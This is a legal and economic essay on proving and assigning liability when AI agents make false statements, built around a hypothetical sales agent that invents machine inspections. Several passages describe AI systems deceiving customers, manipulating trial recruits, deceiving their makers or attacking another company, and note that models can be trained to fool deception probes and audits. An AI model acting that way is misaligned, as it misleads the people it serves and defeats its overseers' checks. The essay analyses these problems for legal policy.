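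He might still sue for breach of warranty, which doesn't depend on the agent's aim. He would need the agent's message, the contract and evidence that nobody had inspected the machine. If gathering this proof cost $10,000 and gave him a 90% chance of winning, the expected award of $36,000 would make the claim worthwhile. Also claiming deceit would help him mainly if the contract limited the dealer's liability or if the court might award punitive damages.

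The condition applies when each side pays its own lawyers, as is usual in the United States. In England the loser generally also pays most of the winner's costs. If each side spent $500,000 and the loser paid all the costs, a buyer with a 40% chance of winning would need damages above $1.5 million.

Buyers can share some of these costs. Thirty-two buyers who had each lost $40,000 would have a combined claim of $1.28 million, just enough to justify spending $500,000. They could all use one set of tests to show that the agent tends to invent inspections. But each buyer would also have to prove what the agent intended in his own conversation, and that evidence is harder to share.

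### What the evidence costs

The $500,000 figure is invented but plausible for a case with several experts. In *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (2003), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, calculated that starting a suit would cost $5,000 if a lawyer spent 20 hours on it at $250 an hour, about the average rate for a law firm partner in 2001. At that rate, $500,000 pays for 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Shavell's later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive, though the underlying studies date from 1985 to 2000.

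Computing may be a small part of the cost. Karvonen and colleagues paid $1 to $2 for each of their AI investigations, so a hundred at that price would cost less than one hour of the lawyer's time. The buyer would spend far more on people who can negotiate access to the model, design the tests and defend them in court.

Guha and colleagues describe AI audits as "effective but expensive". An auditor may struggle to isolate one algorithm on a platform that runs dozens side by side, and a company that frequently updates its system may need a new audit each time. These costs burden small companies most. Somebody also has to check the auditors. The public board that inspects accounting firms in the United States reviewed more than 800 audits in 2022 and expected to find deficiencies in about 40% of them, even though financial auditing is much older than AI auditing.

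*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes how the cost of proof affects people who use AI for legal help because they can't afford a lawyer. If the advice is wrong, they can rarely afford to prove it, so careless providers face too few claims.

### Why higher damages only partly restore deterrence

Suppose the dealer's agent makes five false statements about inspections a year, and each costs a buyer $40,000. For $30,000 a year, the dealer could install a check that searches the inspection file before the agent mentions an inspection. This would reduce the false statements to one a year and save buyers $160,000. The dealer would install the check if it had to pay for all the harm. But if it expected to pay for less than about 19% of the harm, or for none because its buyers never sue, the check would cost the dealer more than it saved.

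The traditional remedy is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is now the chance that a harmful act leads to payment. If every buyer sued and 40% won, the dealer would pay for 40% of the harm on average. Multiplying damages by 2.5 would raise its expected payments to the full harm.

The multiplier does less for buyers who would not sue in the first place. With damages at 2.5 times the loss and a 40% chance of winning, the expected award equals the loss, so a buyer facing legal costs of $500,000 would sue only if he had lost more than that. Without the multiplier, he would sue only if he had lost more than $1.25 million. A buyer who lost $40,000 would still not sue, because he would need a multiplier above 31 to make the claim worth bringing.

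A fixed multiplier can also deter too much. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, points out that courts are usually more likely to punish serious violations than marginal ones. A dealer whose agent invents inspections every day is more likely to be caught than one whose agent does it once a year. Restraining the agent therefore reduces both the harm and the dealer's chance of paying for each case, which already gives the dealer some extra incentive. Craswell concludes that a multiplier applied equally to all defendants should usually be below 1/q. The alternative is to calculate each defendant's chance of escaping liability, which few legal systems attempt.

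The multiplier also makes wrong verdicts more expensive, because it applies even when a court mistakes a misread serial number for a lie. A dealer with $300,000 in assets has nothing more to lose once its expected judgment exceeds that amount. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* describes the same problem in young companies that can give automated legal advice to thousands of people but could pay for only a fraction of the damage from a systematic error.

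American courts also have limited freedom to use the multiplier, because punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. A buyer will therefore usually have to prove a state of mind to get higher damages, even if the buyer is seeking them because a state of mind was hard to prove.

### When accuracy is worth its price

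A suit can be worthwhile for the plaintiff but wasteful for society, or the reverse. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident costs the victim $1,000, and a $10 precaution would reduce its probability from 10% to 1%. Suing costs $3,000 and defending costs $2,000. No victim sues, so nobody takes the precaution, and the expected loss is $100. If victims did sue, injurers would take the precaution, and the expected total would fall to $70, including legal costs. In another example, the accident costs $10,000 and no precaution exists. Victims gain by suing, so they do, which adds an average of $500 in legal costs per potential accident without preventing any accidents.

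The same test applies to spending on accuracy. Kaplow (2024) remarks that a society would destroy itself if it spent its whole national income on finding the truth in one tort case. So there must be a limit, but the example doesn't show where it is, and there is no obvious unit for measuring how close a court has come to the truth. In *Accuracy in Adjudication* (1998), Kaplow found that the benefits of accuracy vary greatly by context.

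Shavell gives a reason for this variation when he discusses how courts measure losses. Drivers don't know how much a pedestrian earns, so they will drive about as carefully whether courts measure lost earnings precisely or use an average. Precision improves precautions mainly when the injurer could have predicted the loss. But each side will still pay up to a dollar to move the award by a dollar, so litigants tend to spend too much on proving the size of the loss.

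The same reasoning applies to an AI agent's aim. If the dealer could have learned beforehand that one model lies to make sales while another only misreads files, a heavier penalty for lies would have given it a reason to choose the second. If no test available to the dealer could have told them apart, a correct finding about the agent's aim three years later would not have changed its choice. The developer can usually test more thoroughly, so accurate findings about the agent's aim probably deter more in claims against the developer.

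### Comparing three rules

Suppose a legislature has to choose whether buyers must prove a deceptive aim, must prove negligence, or can recover under strict liability. In Shavell's simplest model, strict liability and negligence lead to equally good precautions. Let x be spending on precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm. Society wants to minimise:

x + p(x)h

A strictly liable dealer pays both terms, so it chooses the best x. Under negligence, it avoids liability by spending what the court considers adequate. If the court sets that amount correctly, the dealer again chooses the best x. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the rules in more detail and explicitly assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run.

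Under strict liability, the court in this model needs to observe only the harm. Under negligence, it must also determine which precautions were best and which ones the dealer took. It can't count precautions it can't see, such as how carefully someone read the conversations used for fine-tuning. A dealer that meets the negligence standard also pays nothing for the harm from the remaining false statements, so it may have the agent handle too many conversations. A strictly liable dealer takes that harm into account.

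Liability would matter less if buyers knew how often each dealer's agent invented inspections, because they would pay the worst dealers less. Buyers can hardly observe this, and Shavell shows that firms then need liability as a reason to take care. If buyers also underestimate the average risk, strict liability has the added advantage of raising the price to reflect it.

Shavell finds that neither strict liability nor negligence is clearly better once legal costs are included. Strict liability leads to more claims, but each costs less because nobody has to prove negligence, and the parties settle more often. The invented figures below show annual costs for a group of dealers, in thousands of dollars.

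| Cost | Proof of deceptive aim | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining harm to buyers | 700 | 400 | 350 |
| Precautions | 50 | 150 | 180 |
| Proof and other legal costs | 150 | 200 | 120 |
| Errors | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Total | 960 | 820 | 680 |

Errors are the side effects of wrong verdicts, such as dealers withdrawing useful agents or adding unnecessary checks to protect themselves. The table leaves out damages because they only transfer money from dealers to buyers.

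Strict liability is cheapest here, but it would cost more than negligence if its legal costs rose from 120 to more than 260. This could happen if buyers blamed the agent's words whenever a machine broke down, and the parties disputed whether an inspection would have revealed the fault. Buyers who expect full compensation may also stop asking for the certificate. Shavell's usual answer is to deny compensation to careless victims, but the court then has to investigate how careful the buyer was.

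Even if proving a deceptive aim cost nothing, that rule would not rank first. Its total cost would fall from 960 to 810, slightly below negligence but still well above strict liability. Most of its cost is harm that the rule fails to prevent, partly because a dealer under this rule pays nothing for its agent's mistakes.

Better proof could also bring more claims and so prevent more lies. Suppose inspection tools became cheap and accurate enough to reduce harm to 450, legal costs to 50 and errors to 20, while dealers doubled their spending on precautions to 100. The rule that requires proof of a deceptive aim would then cost 620 in total and be the cheapest. But harm could fall this far only if much of it came from lies rather than misread files. The same tools would probably also help strictly liable dealers find and fix lying agents, so the total under strict liability would fall below 680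 too.

### Reasons to pay for the proof

Knowing why an agent made a false statement helps predict what it will do next. If the agent misread a serial number, the dealer can correct the file format. If it lied to make a sale and is then barred from mentioning inspections, it may instead invent a previous owner who loved the machine. A judge deciding whether to order the dealer to add a filter or to stop using the agent therefore has good reason to ask why the agent made the false statement.

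Deception can also justify heavier damages on purely economic grounds. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that deterrence ordinarily justifies such damages only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Lies may be harder to discover than mistakes because a lying agent has a reason to hide them. If buyers discovered and proved half the mistakes but only a tenth of the lies, the simple multiplier would set damages at twice the harm for mistakes and ten times the harm for lies. Using the same multiplier for both would deter mistakes too much or lies too little.

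The table also gives equal weight to a dollar lost to a lie and a dollar lost to a mistake. Many buyers would consider the lie worse, and the law of deceit partly reflects that feeling. But the agent's aim is a reliable sign that the defendant is to blame only if the defendant had some control over that aim. A developer that rewarded its model for closing sales and ignored signs of lying is easier to blame than a careful dealer that rented the model.

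A rule based on aims could spare careful developers. Under strict liability, a developer pays even for accidents that no reasonable effort would have prevented. It still has a reason to be careful, since carelessness would mean more accidents to pay for, but one unlucky case might drive a small company out of the market. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes private insurance as a more efficient response to unexpected losses than strict liability, citing car accidents and medical expenses as precedents. It also concedes that a negligence rule can be harsh on victims when an AI system's complexity hides the details of what went wrong, and says that strict liability remains a viable option for AI.

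### Rules that reward ignorance and opacity

If liability depends on what a company knew, the company can profit from learning less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer's model is disposed to report inspections that never happened. That disposition would cost buyers $4 million. A test that finds it costs $50,000, and removing the disposition costs $1 million.

| Rule | Expected cost to the developer without the test | Expected cost with the test |
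|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| Liability only for a known disposition | $0 | $150,000 |

A strictly liable developer runs the test, but one that is liable only for what it knows does better by not testing, even though this leaves buyers with an expected loss of $400,000. Shavell similarly criticizes rules that excuse unforeseeable accidents because they give injurers less reason to become informed.

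Rules against deliberate ignorance close part of this gap. The *Model Penal Code* treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, but 10% is not a high probability. A court might still find the developer reckless if it thought that selling the model without a $50,000 test was an unjustifiable risk. The buyer would also have to show that the developer was aware of the 10% chance, and a developer that had never estimated it could deny being aware of it.

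Rules based on inspection have a different weakness. If a buyer can win only with readable evidence of the agent's aim, developers have a reason not to make their models' reasoning easy to read. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, which examines government checklists for buying AI, warns that "a requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection".

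Companies can also control what an inspector sees. Guha and colleagues describe how HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. The company appears to have severely limited the audit's scope, and anyone who wanted to read it had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Another hiring company, Pymetrics, framed the questions its "neutral" auditors asked. Even honest inspectors may disagree. In one study, health inspectors looking at identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation, though training and peer review improved their consistency.

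Publishing an audit's method in advance would make the audit more predictable, but would also help developers train for it. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* notes that information released for audits can help people game a system. If liability depended on a deception probe's score, a developer could train its model until the score fell. The developer would then avoid liability whether the training had made the model more honest or had changed only the signals that the probe detects.

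Strict liability doesn't remove the incentive to hide facts, since a dealer that pays for every false statement still benefits if buyers never learn that the inspection didn't happen. But the buyer has to uncover only this fact, not why the agent claimed there was an inspection. *Acting with AI* (2026), which defends a fault-based approach, accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of how a person and an AI system interacted is unavailable.

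### Weil's proposal for developers

Weil would apply strict liability to developers because nobody understands their systems well enough. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that the negligence inquiry is too narrow. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he had been speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would probably examine a developer's tests and safeguards, but not whether it was reasonable to train and release a system with "poorly understood capabilities and goals".

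American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. A person who blasts with dynamite must pay for injuries from flying rubble even if he took every reasonable precaution, and the owner of a pet tiger must pay for injuries from its bites. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat creating powerful AI systems that nobody understands as another such activity.

The victim would not have to prove what the system's goals were. Uncertainty about those goals would support liability instead of defeating the claim, and developers often acknowledge that uncertainty. Developers would also have a good reason to investigate, because they would pay for the harm whether or not they knew of the danger.

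The existing doctrine would not help the machinery buyer. It covers uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm, but online selling is common and the buyer's loss was financial. The requirement that the activity be uncommon could prevent strict liability even for dangerous systems as more companies build and use them. Shavell (2018), in *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts*, argues that courts are wrong to restrict strict liability to uncommon activities.

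Weil is most concerned with disasters so large that the developer could never pay for them or no working court would be left. In his full article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such cases. He would therefore make developers pay in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates them into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer would pay for these injuries and for the risk that a similar system might do something much worse.

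The amount depends on how many such near misses occur for each disaster. If a disaster would cause harm H and there are N near misses per disaster, the developer should pay about H/N extra for each near miss. For harm of $1 trillion, the extra payment is $1 billion if N is 1,000, but $100 billion if N is 10, which few companies could pay. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if near misses are rare, and says the law might then need to require advance approval, as it does for drugs.

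Under this part of the proposal, courts would again have to consider the agent's inner state. The recruitment system may have manipulated people because it pursued its target against its makers' wishes, or it may have copied misleading phrases from an old leaflet. Only the first explanation suggests that a more capable version might deceive its makers about something larger. A court would have to decide between the two explanations before it could estimate the larger risk, with billions of dollars at stake. Weil recognises that courts will need new methods for estimating these risks. Another obstacle is that existing law has no precedent for punitive damages based on harm that hasn't happened.

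Readers of Weil's summary worried that developers would learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the disasters. The drug company might train its system never to manipulate patients but leave its tendency to deceive its makers in place. Weil acknowledges this problem and would have courts award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That limit is sensible, but courts would have to establish another difficult fact about the model to apply it.

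### Innovation and insurance

Critics fear that strict liability would slow useful AI development. Weil answers that if a product's benefits clearly exceed its risks, developers and their customers will be willing to pay for the harm and continue at about the same pace. Liability would slow them only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, which is when society should want more caution.

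This answer is convincing if developers receive most of the benefits they create, but they may not. Suppose a system brings society benefits worth $100 million, earns its developer $30 million after other costs, and causes expected harm of $50 million. Society gains from the system, but a developer that must pay for all the harm would withdraw it. Weil himself says that developers underinvest in safety research because they can't capture much of its value. The same reasoning would apply to other research that benefits people who don't pay for it.

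Weil also criticizes the narrower liability that Anthropic supported during debate over SB 1047, an earlier California bill. Anthropic proposed that a developer should share liability for an actual catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and this contributed materially to the harm. Weil replies that following best practices may not be enough while the technical problem is unsolved. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that liability addresses the central problem directly, in response to those who think tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulators act. He acknowledges that liability can drive developers to countries with weaker rules, and judgments against them may be hard to enforce if they have few assets where the victims live.

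Weil would also require insurance, because a developer that can't pay for the harm it causes has too little to lose. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the notice for a talk he gave in February, describes insurance requirements that would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover a model would not be allowed to train or release it. Without such a requirement, many companies would buy too little cover. In Shavell's example, a person with $10,000 buys insurance against a $100,000 judgment, and most of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim.

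Compulsory insurance improves precautions only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones and charge them accordingly. If every developer pays the same premium, insurance removes much of the reason to be careful. Insurers would therefore need access to models, reliable tests and experts to run them, which the machinery buyer couldn't afford. But insurers could spread the cost over every customer of a model instead of paying it again in each lawsuit. They would also have a simpler question to answer, because a premium depends on the likely frequency and cost of the agent's false statements. They would need to know whether the agent was lying or misreading serial numbers only if that helped to predict next year's claims.

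## Rules that replace or presume proof of inner states

Legislators, like insurers, can avoid asking why the sales agent makes false statements. They can drop the mental-state element from a rule, or presume that state and let the company disprove it.

### An offence without a mental element

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest adapting the *Model Penal Code*'s offence of deceptive business practice for AI agents, and call the result "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human offence. An agent would commit it by making a false or misleading statement to obtain property when a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive capabilities would have expected the harmful consequence. They argue that, for public policy, whether AI agents make harmful false statements in commerce matters more than whether the agents are morally culpable. They offer this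 as one possible approach, along with a separate criminal code for AI agents that omits some mental-state elements or replaces them with objective tests.

The machinery dealer's agent would probably commit this offence whether it lied, repeated a stock phrase or misread a serial number. A reasonable person who saw an empty inspection file would expect the message to mislead the buyer, and one who saw a report for another machine would notice that the serial numbers differ. The agent would have a good defence if the workshop had typed the wrong number on the report. The expert would need to examine the file and the message, but not the model's weights.

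The wording would need revision. If the "harmful consequence" is the breakdown, an agent could lie about inspecting a nearly new machine without liability arising, because a reasonable person would expect such a machine to run well. The Code's own offence avoids this problem because it concerns the falsity of the statement. Judging the agent by its own cognitive capabilities also gives the developer a reason to argue that its model reads tables badly.

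A conviction would no longer distinguish a model that lied from one that read carelessly. That distinction matters for punishment, and for other dealers who want to know whether a model with several convictions is dishonest or just makes mistakes with serial numbers. It matters less for O'Keefe and colleagues' main purpose, which is to give developers a standard to design for.

### The reasonable agent

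*Acting with AI* focuses on the system's design and calls human intent and the model's internal representations "dead ends" for courts. It proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care for developers. Under this standard, the agent must describe its plan and get confirmation before any high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible, affects third parties or has legal consequences. It must show sources and uncertainty when it makes a recommendation that someone may rely on. During long tasks, it must check that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The developer or deployer must also keep tamper-evident logs of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

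The paper gives the example of a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). A court applying the standard would ask whether the system had a spending cap or a confirmation step, and would not need to decide what the agent was trying to achieve.

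Telling a buyer that a machine passed inspection affects a third party and can create a warranty, so the dealer's agent would need someone to confirm the message first. If the system had no confirmation step, the buyer could argue that its design was negligent. A judge can check for a confirmation step far more easily than for a motive. But the paper accepts that users may get used to confirmation requests, and a clerk who approves two hundred messages a day may soon stop opening the files. A dealer with such a clerk could look more careful than one whose software reliably blocks any inspection claim that lacks a certificate.

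The paper's rule for allocating liability also depends on the agent's aims. If the harmful step was a means to the user's goal, the court applies a test from independent contractor law, based on who controlled the methods. If the agent substituted a goal of its own, the developer is strictly liable. To decide which happened, the court looks in the log for "declared subgoals" or tool calls that connect the user's goal to the harmful step. An invented inspection plainly serves the dealer's goal of selling machines. But if the agent had given away repairs, the parties could argue about whether it was trying to close sales or to please customers. Any subgoals it declared in its written reasoning might leave out what had influenced it.

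### No defence of autonomy

California has enacted a much narrower rule. Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

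The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had used the defence successfully. Its example of a failed attempt is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

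The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts would read California's *AB 316* as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Legislature clarified this point with amendments in September 2025, and the statute now expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

Under AB 316, the machinery dealer therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. But according to the committee's analysis, plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. If nobody at the dealership knew the statement was false, the dealer can still raise that in its defense, because a buyer claiming deceit must prove knowledge or recklessness.

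Judges will also have to distinguish the defense "the agent did this by itself", which the statute bars, from "nobody could have foreseen this", which it allows. California's own lawsuit against OpenAI shows how similar the two can be. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over about two and a half days in July 2026. The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their tasks. On this theory, the models' dispositions matter a great deal because the company knew about them.

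AB 316's wording may not suit that case well, since it refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the plaintiff here is the state. It fits private claims better. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve coordinated cases over psychological harm that the plaintiffs attribute to ChatGPT.

### Rhode Island's presumed state of mind

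Legislators in Rhode Island also tried to supply the state of mind by statute. Senator Victoria Gu's S 358 and its House counterpart, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), would have made developers of very large models strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model. They would have been liable only if the AI system's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had an adult human done it. The developer would not have been liable if the user, or a company that had modified the model, intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

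For torts that depend on a state of mind, the court would ask whether a person who acted similarly in similar circumstances would probably have had that state of mind. If so, it would presume that the AI system had it too. The developer could offer evidence against the presumption, but the jury would have to accept it unless persuaded that the system lacked that state of mind. The developer could not argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

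Suppose the log shows that the sales agent opened the correct file, found nothing in it and told the buyer that the machine had passed. A human who did that would almost certainly have been lying, so the court would presume intent to deceive. If the log instead shows that the agent opened a report for a machine with a similar serial number, a human who did the same would probably have been mistaken, so the court would not presume deceit. The rule therefore still separates the two cases. It also shifts the cost of replays and internal inspection to the developer, which has the model. Once the presumption applied, the buyer would win if the evidence were evenly balanced.

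The presumption depends on the human signs of intention that Sheley distrusts, such as a claim to have checked the file that morning. The developer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the agent makes the same claim when it has nothing to gain.

The machinery buyer would probably have lost under the 2025 bill anyway. The bill excluded users, and he was arguably one because he had been chatting with the agent. It also covered only the kinds of harm that support an ordinary negligence claim, which usually exclude purely financial losses. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) dropped both limits and the threshold for model size but kept the presumption.

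The dealer could have counted as a developer under the 2026 bill, because the bill treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as one. It would have given developers an "absolute defense", even against claims under existing law, if they showed that the system met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. Although the bill was meant to help victims, this defense, read literally, could have left the buyer worse off by defeating the warranty claim, which normally succeeds however careful the seller was.

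TechNet (2026) objected that AI systems "do not possess intent, knowledge, or purpose" and called the presumption "an unworkable legal fiction". This objection is weakened by company law's use of similar fictions for more than a century. TechNet's criticism of the defences is stronger. It points out that a general-purpose model does not correspond to a single human job that could set the standard, and that courts would struggle to separate a "capabilities failure", which the bill excuses, from negligence. If the agent misreads a serial number, for example, the error may be both.

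Gabriel Weil supported the 2025 version, calling it "balanced" and "innovation-friendly" in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). Neither version passed. BillTrack50 lists S 358 as dead in June 2025, and Castro's *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI, crypto* (2026) reports that the House bill on AI injuries failed in the 2026 session.

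### Disclosure and presumed defects in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) sets presumptions about products rather than inner states. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. The directive will probably bring the most change in countries such as Germany, where civil courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure.

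An injured person must still prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once he has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present it in an easily understandable form, which matters if the evidence is a file of several billion numbers. The directive then allows these presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

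| What the court finds | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causation is likely | Whichever is likely, or both |

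The last presumption is the most important for AI. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and mentions causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. A claimant who shows that the link is likely does not have to give that explanation.

The directive doesn't cover the machinery buyer's financial loss. It compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data that they don't use exclusively for professional purposes. If the machine's guard had instead come loose and injured the buyer's hand, he could argue that a sales agent that invents safety inspections is a defective product. If the developer disobeyed a court order to disclose its test results, the court would presume the defect. The agent's reason for inventing the inspection would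 not matter.

The developer would have at least one serious defence, based on *Krone* (2021). In that case, a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A court would have to decide whether the agent's sentence is more like that column or a machine's faulty output.

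The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Under the proposal, a buyer who proved that the dealer had breached a relevant duty of care could have asked the court to presume that the breach led the sales agent to write the sentence. Because the agent is not a high-risk system, the court would first have had to find that link excessively difficult to prove. The proposal could have covered financial losses where national law compensates them.

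### Older rules that gave up on motive

Centuries ago, English courts stopped considering a trustee's motive in one kind of case. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hand over the lease and its profits without finding any fraud. It feared that if trustees could keep such leases, few would be renewed for beneficiaries.

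The modern American version is called the no-further-inquiry rule. If a trustee buys trust property for himself, the beneficiary can cancel the sale even if the trustee acted in good faith and paid a fair price. The trustee usually controls the evidence of his own motives, and judges doubted that they could uncover the truth often enough. The sales agent's developer has a similar advantage over the buyer.

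The law professor John Langbein argued in 2005 that the rule dates from a time when courts were much worse at finding facts, and that it now blocks deals that would help the beneficiary. He would let the trustee try to prove that the deal was in the beneficiary's best interest. The rule already has exceptions, such as when the beneficiary consents or a court approves the deal in advance.

A rule this strict would let the dealer's buyer cancel whenever the agent mentioned an inspection without attaching a certificate, even if the inspection had taken place. This would give the dealer a strong reason to attach certificates, but it would also let buyers who had found a cheaper machine elsewhere cancel honest sales.

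American discrimination law can hold an employer liable for the effects of its practices without proof of intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company that had openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department began to require a high-school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for better jobs. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose. The US Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even if the company's intentions were good, because they excluded far more Black applicants and had not been shown to relate to job performance. Without this rule, an employer could have preserved the effects of segregation through neutral-looking tests as long as nobody could prove why it chose them.

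Congress wrote the rule into statute in 1991. If workers show that a practice has a disparate effect, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Workers who prove only effects can obtain back pay and court orders. To obtain compensatory or punitive damages, which make a mistaken verdict more expensive for the employer, they must prove intentional discrimination.

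Critics of disparate-impact liability say that employers avoid lawsuits by adjusting their decisions to produce the right racial proportions. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that the rule puts "a racial thumb on the scales". In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it, although an executive order can't repeal a statute.

A regulator could apply an effects test to the sales agent by comparing its claims with the dealer's files. If the agent mentioned an inspection in 90 sales and the dealer had certificates for only 60, a third of the claims would lack support, and the dealer would have to explain the difference. This would reveal a pattern that no single buyer could see, but it would do little for a buyer who was the only one misled. The dealer might also try to improve the figure, much as the critics say employers do, for example by stopping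 the agent from mentioning inspections at all. Buyers would then lose the 60 true statements along with the 30 unsupported ones.

### Records, tests and safe harbours

A legislature that wants to keep mental-state elements can make them cheaper to prove. Suppose the law required the dealer to keep its conversations, instructions and inspection files, and the developer to keep each version of the model available for replays. If this cut the cost of proving the agent's aim from $500,000 to $15,000 and raised the buyer's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, suing would be worthwhile for losses above $25,000 instead of $1.25 million, so the buyer who lost $40,000 could afford to allege deceit.

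Such a duty also needs a penalty for missing records, because an American federal court can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to a company only if the company lost them deliberately. *Acting with AI* would treat missing or selectively designed logs as evidence of a defective design, and would let courts draw an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof. A developer would then gain much less by recording nothing. However, companies would store more of their customers' conversations, and an honest dealer whose server failed might lose a case it should have won.

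The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems, generally for at least six months. Its high-risk list does not include selling used machinery. Even if it did, logs kept for only six months could be gone by the time a buyer's machine breaks down in its second year.

A duty to test would stop developers from benefiting by not looking for bad dispositions. For example, the law could require a developer to run a thousand conversations in which the inspection file is empty, and to keep the results. A developer that saw its model invent 30 inspections in those tests and released it unchanged would find it hard to deny recklessness. The buyer could prove recklessness from the developer's own report, without inferring anything about the agent's aims.

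Developers would accept such duties more readily if passing the tests protected them from lawsuits. A California bill, SB 813, offered such protection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2025 summary, a private organisation designated by the attorney general could certify a model, and courts would then presume that the developer was not liable for harm the model caused. The buyer could rebut the presumption, but would need the same evidence that he couldn't afford before.

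The value of this kind of safe harbour depends on how accurate the audit is. At AuditBench's best detection rate of 58%, an audit would certify 42 of every 100 models disposed to invent inspections. If each of those 42 models cost buyers $4 million, the safe harbour would cover $168 million of harm, and the models' developers would have less reason to keep looking for the problem.

A model with the disposition has a 42% chance of passing one audit but an 80% chance of passing at least one of three independent audits, so a developer that had to report only its best result could get most of its bad models certified. The law would have to count every attempt. The certificate would also have to cover the model with the dealer's instructions and files, because a model that is honest in the developer's tests may invent inspections in the dealer's shop.

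A legislature could also limit the certificate's protection. It could shield a developer from punitive damages but leave it liable for the buyer's actual loss, much as heavier remedies in discrimination law require proof of intent. Or it could end the protection once the developer learns of credible complaints. If the agent told three buyers about inspections that never took place, their complaints are better evidence about the agent than a clean audit from the year before.
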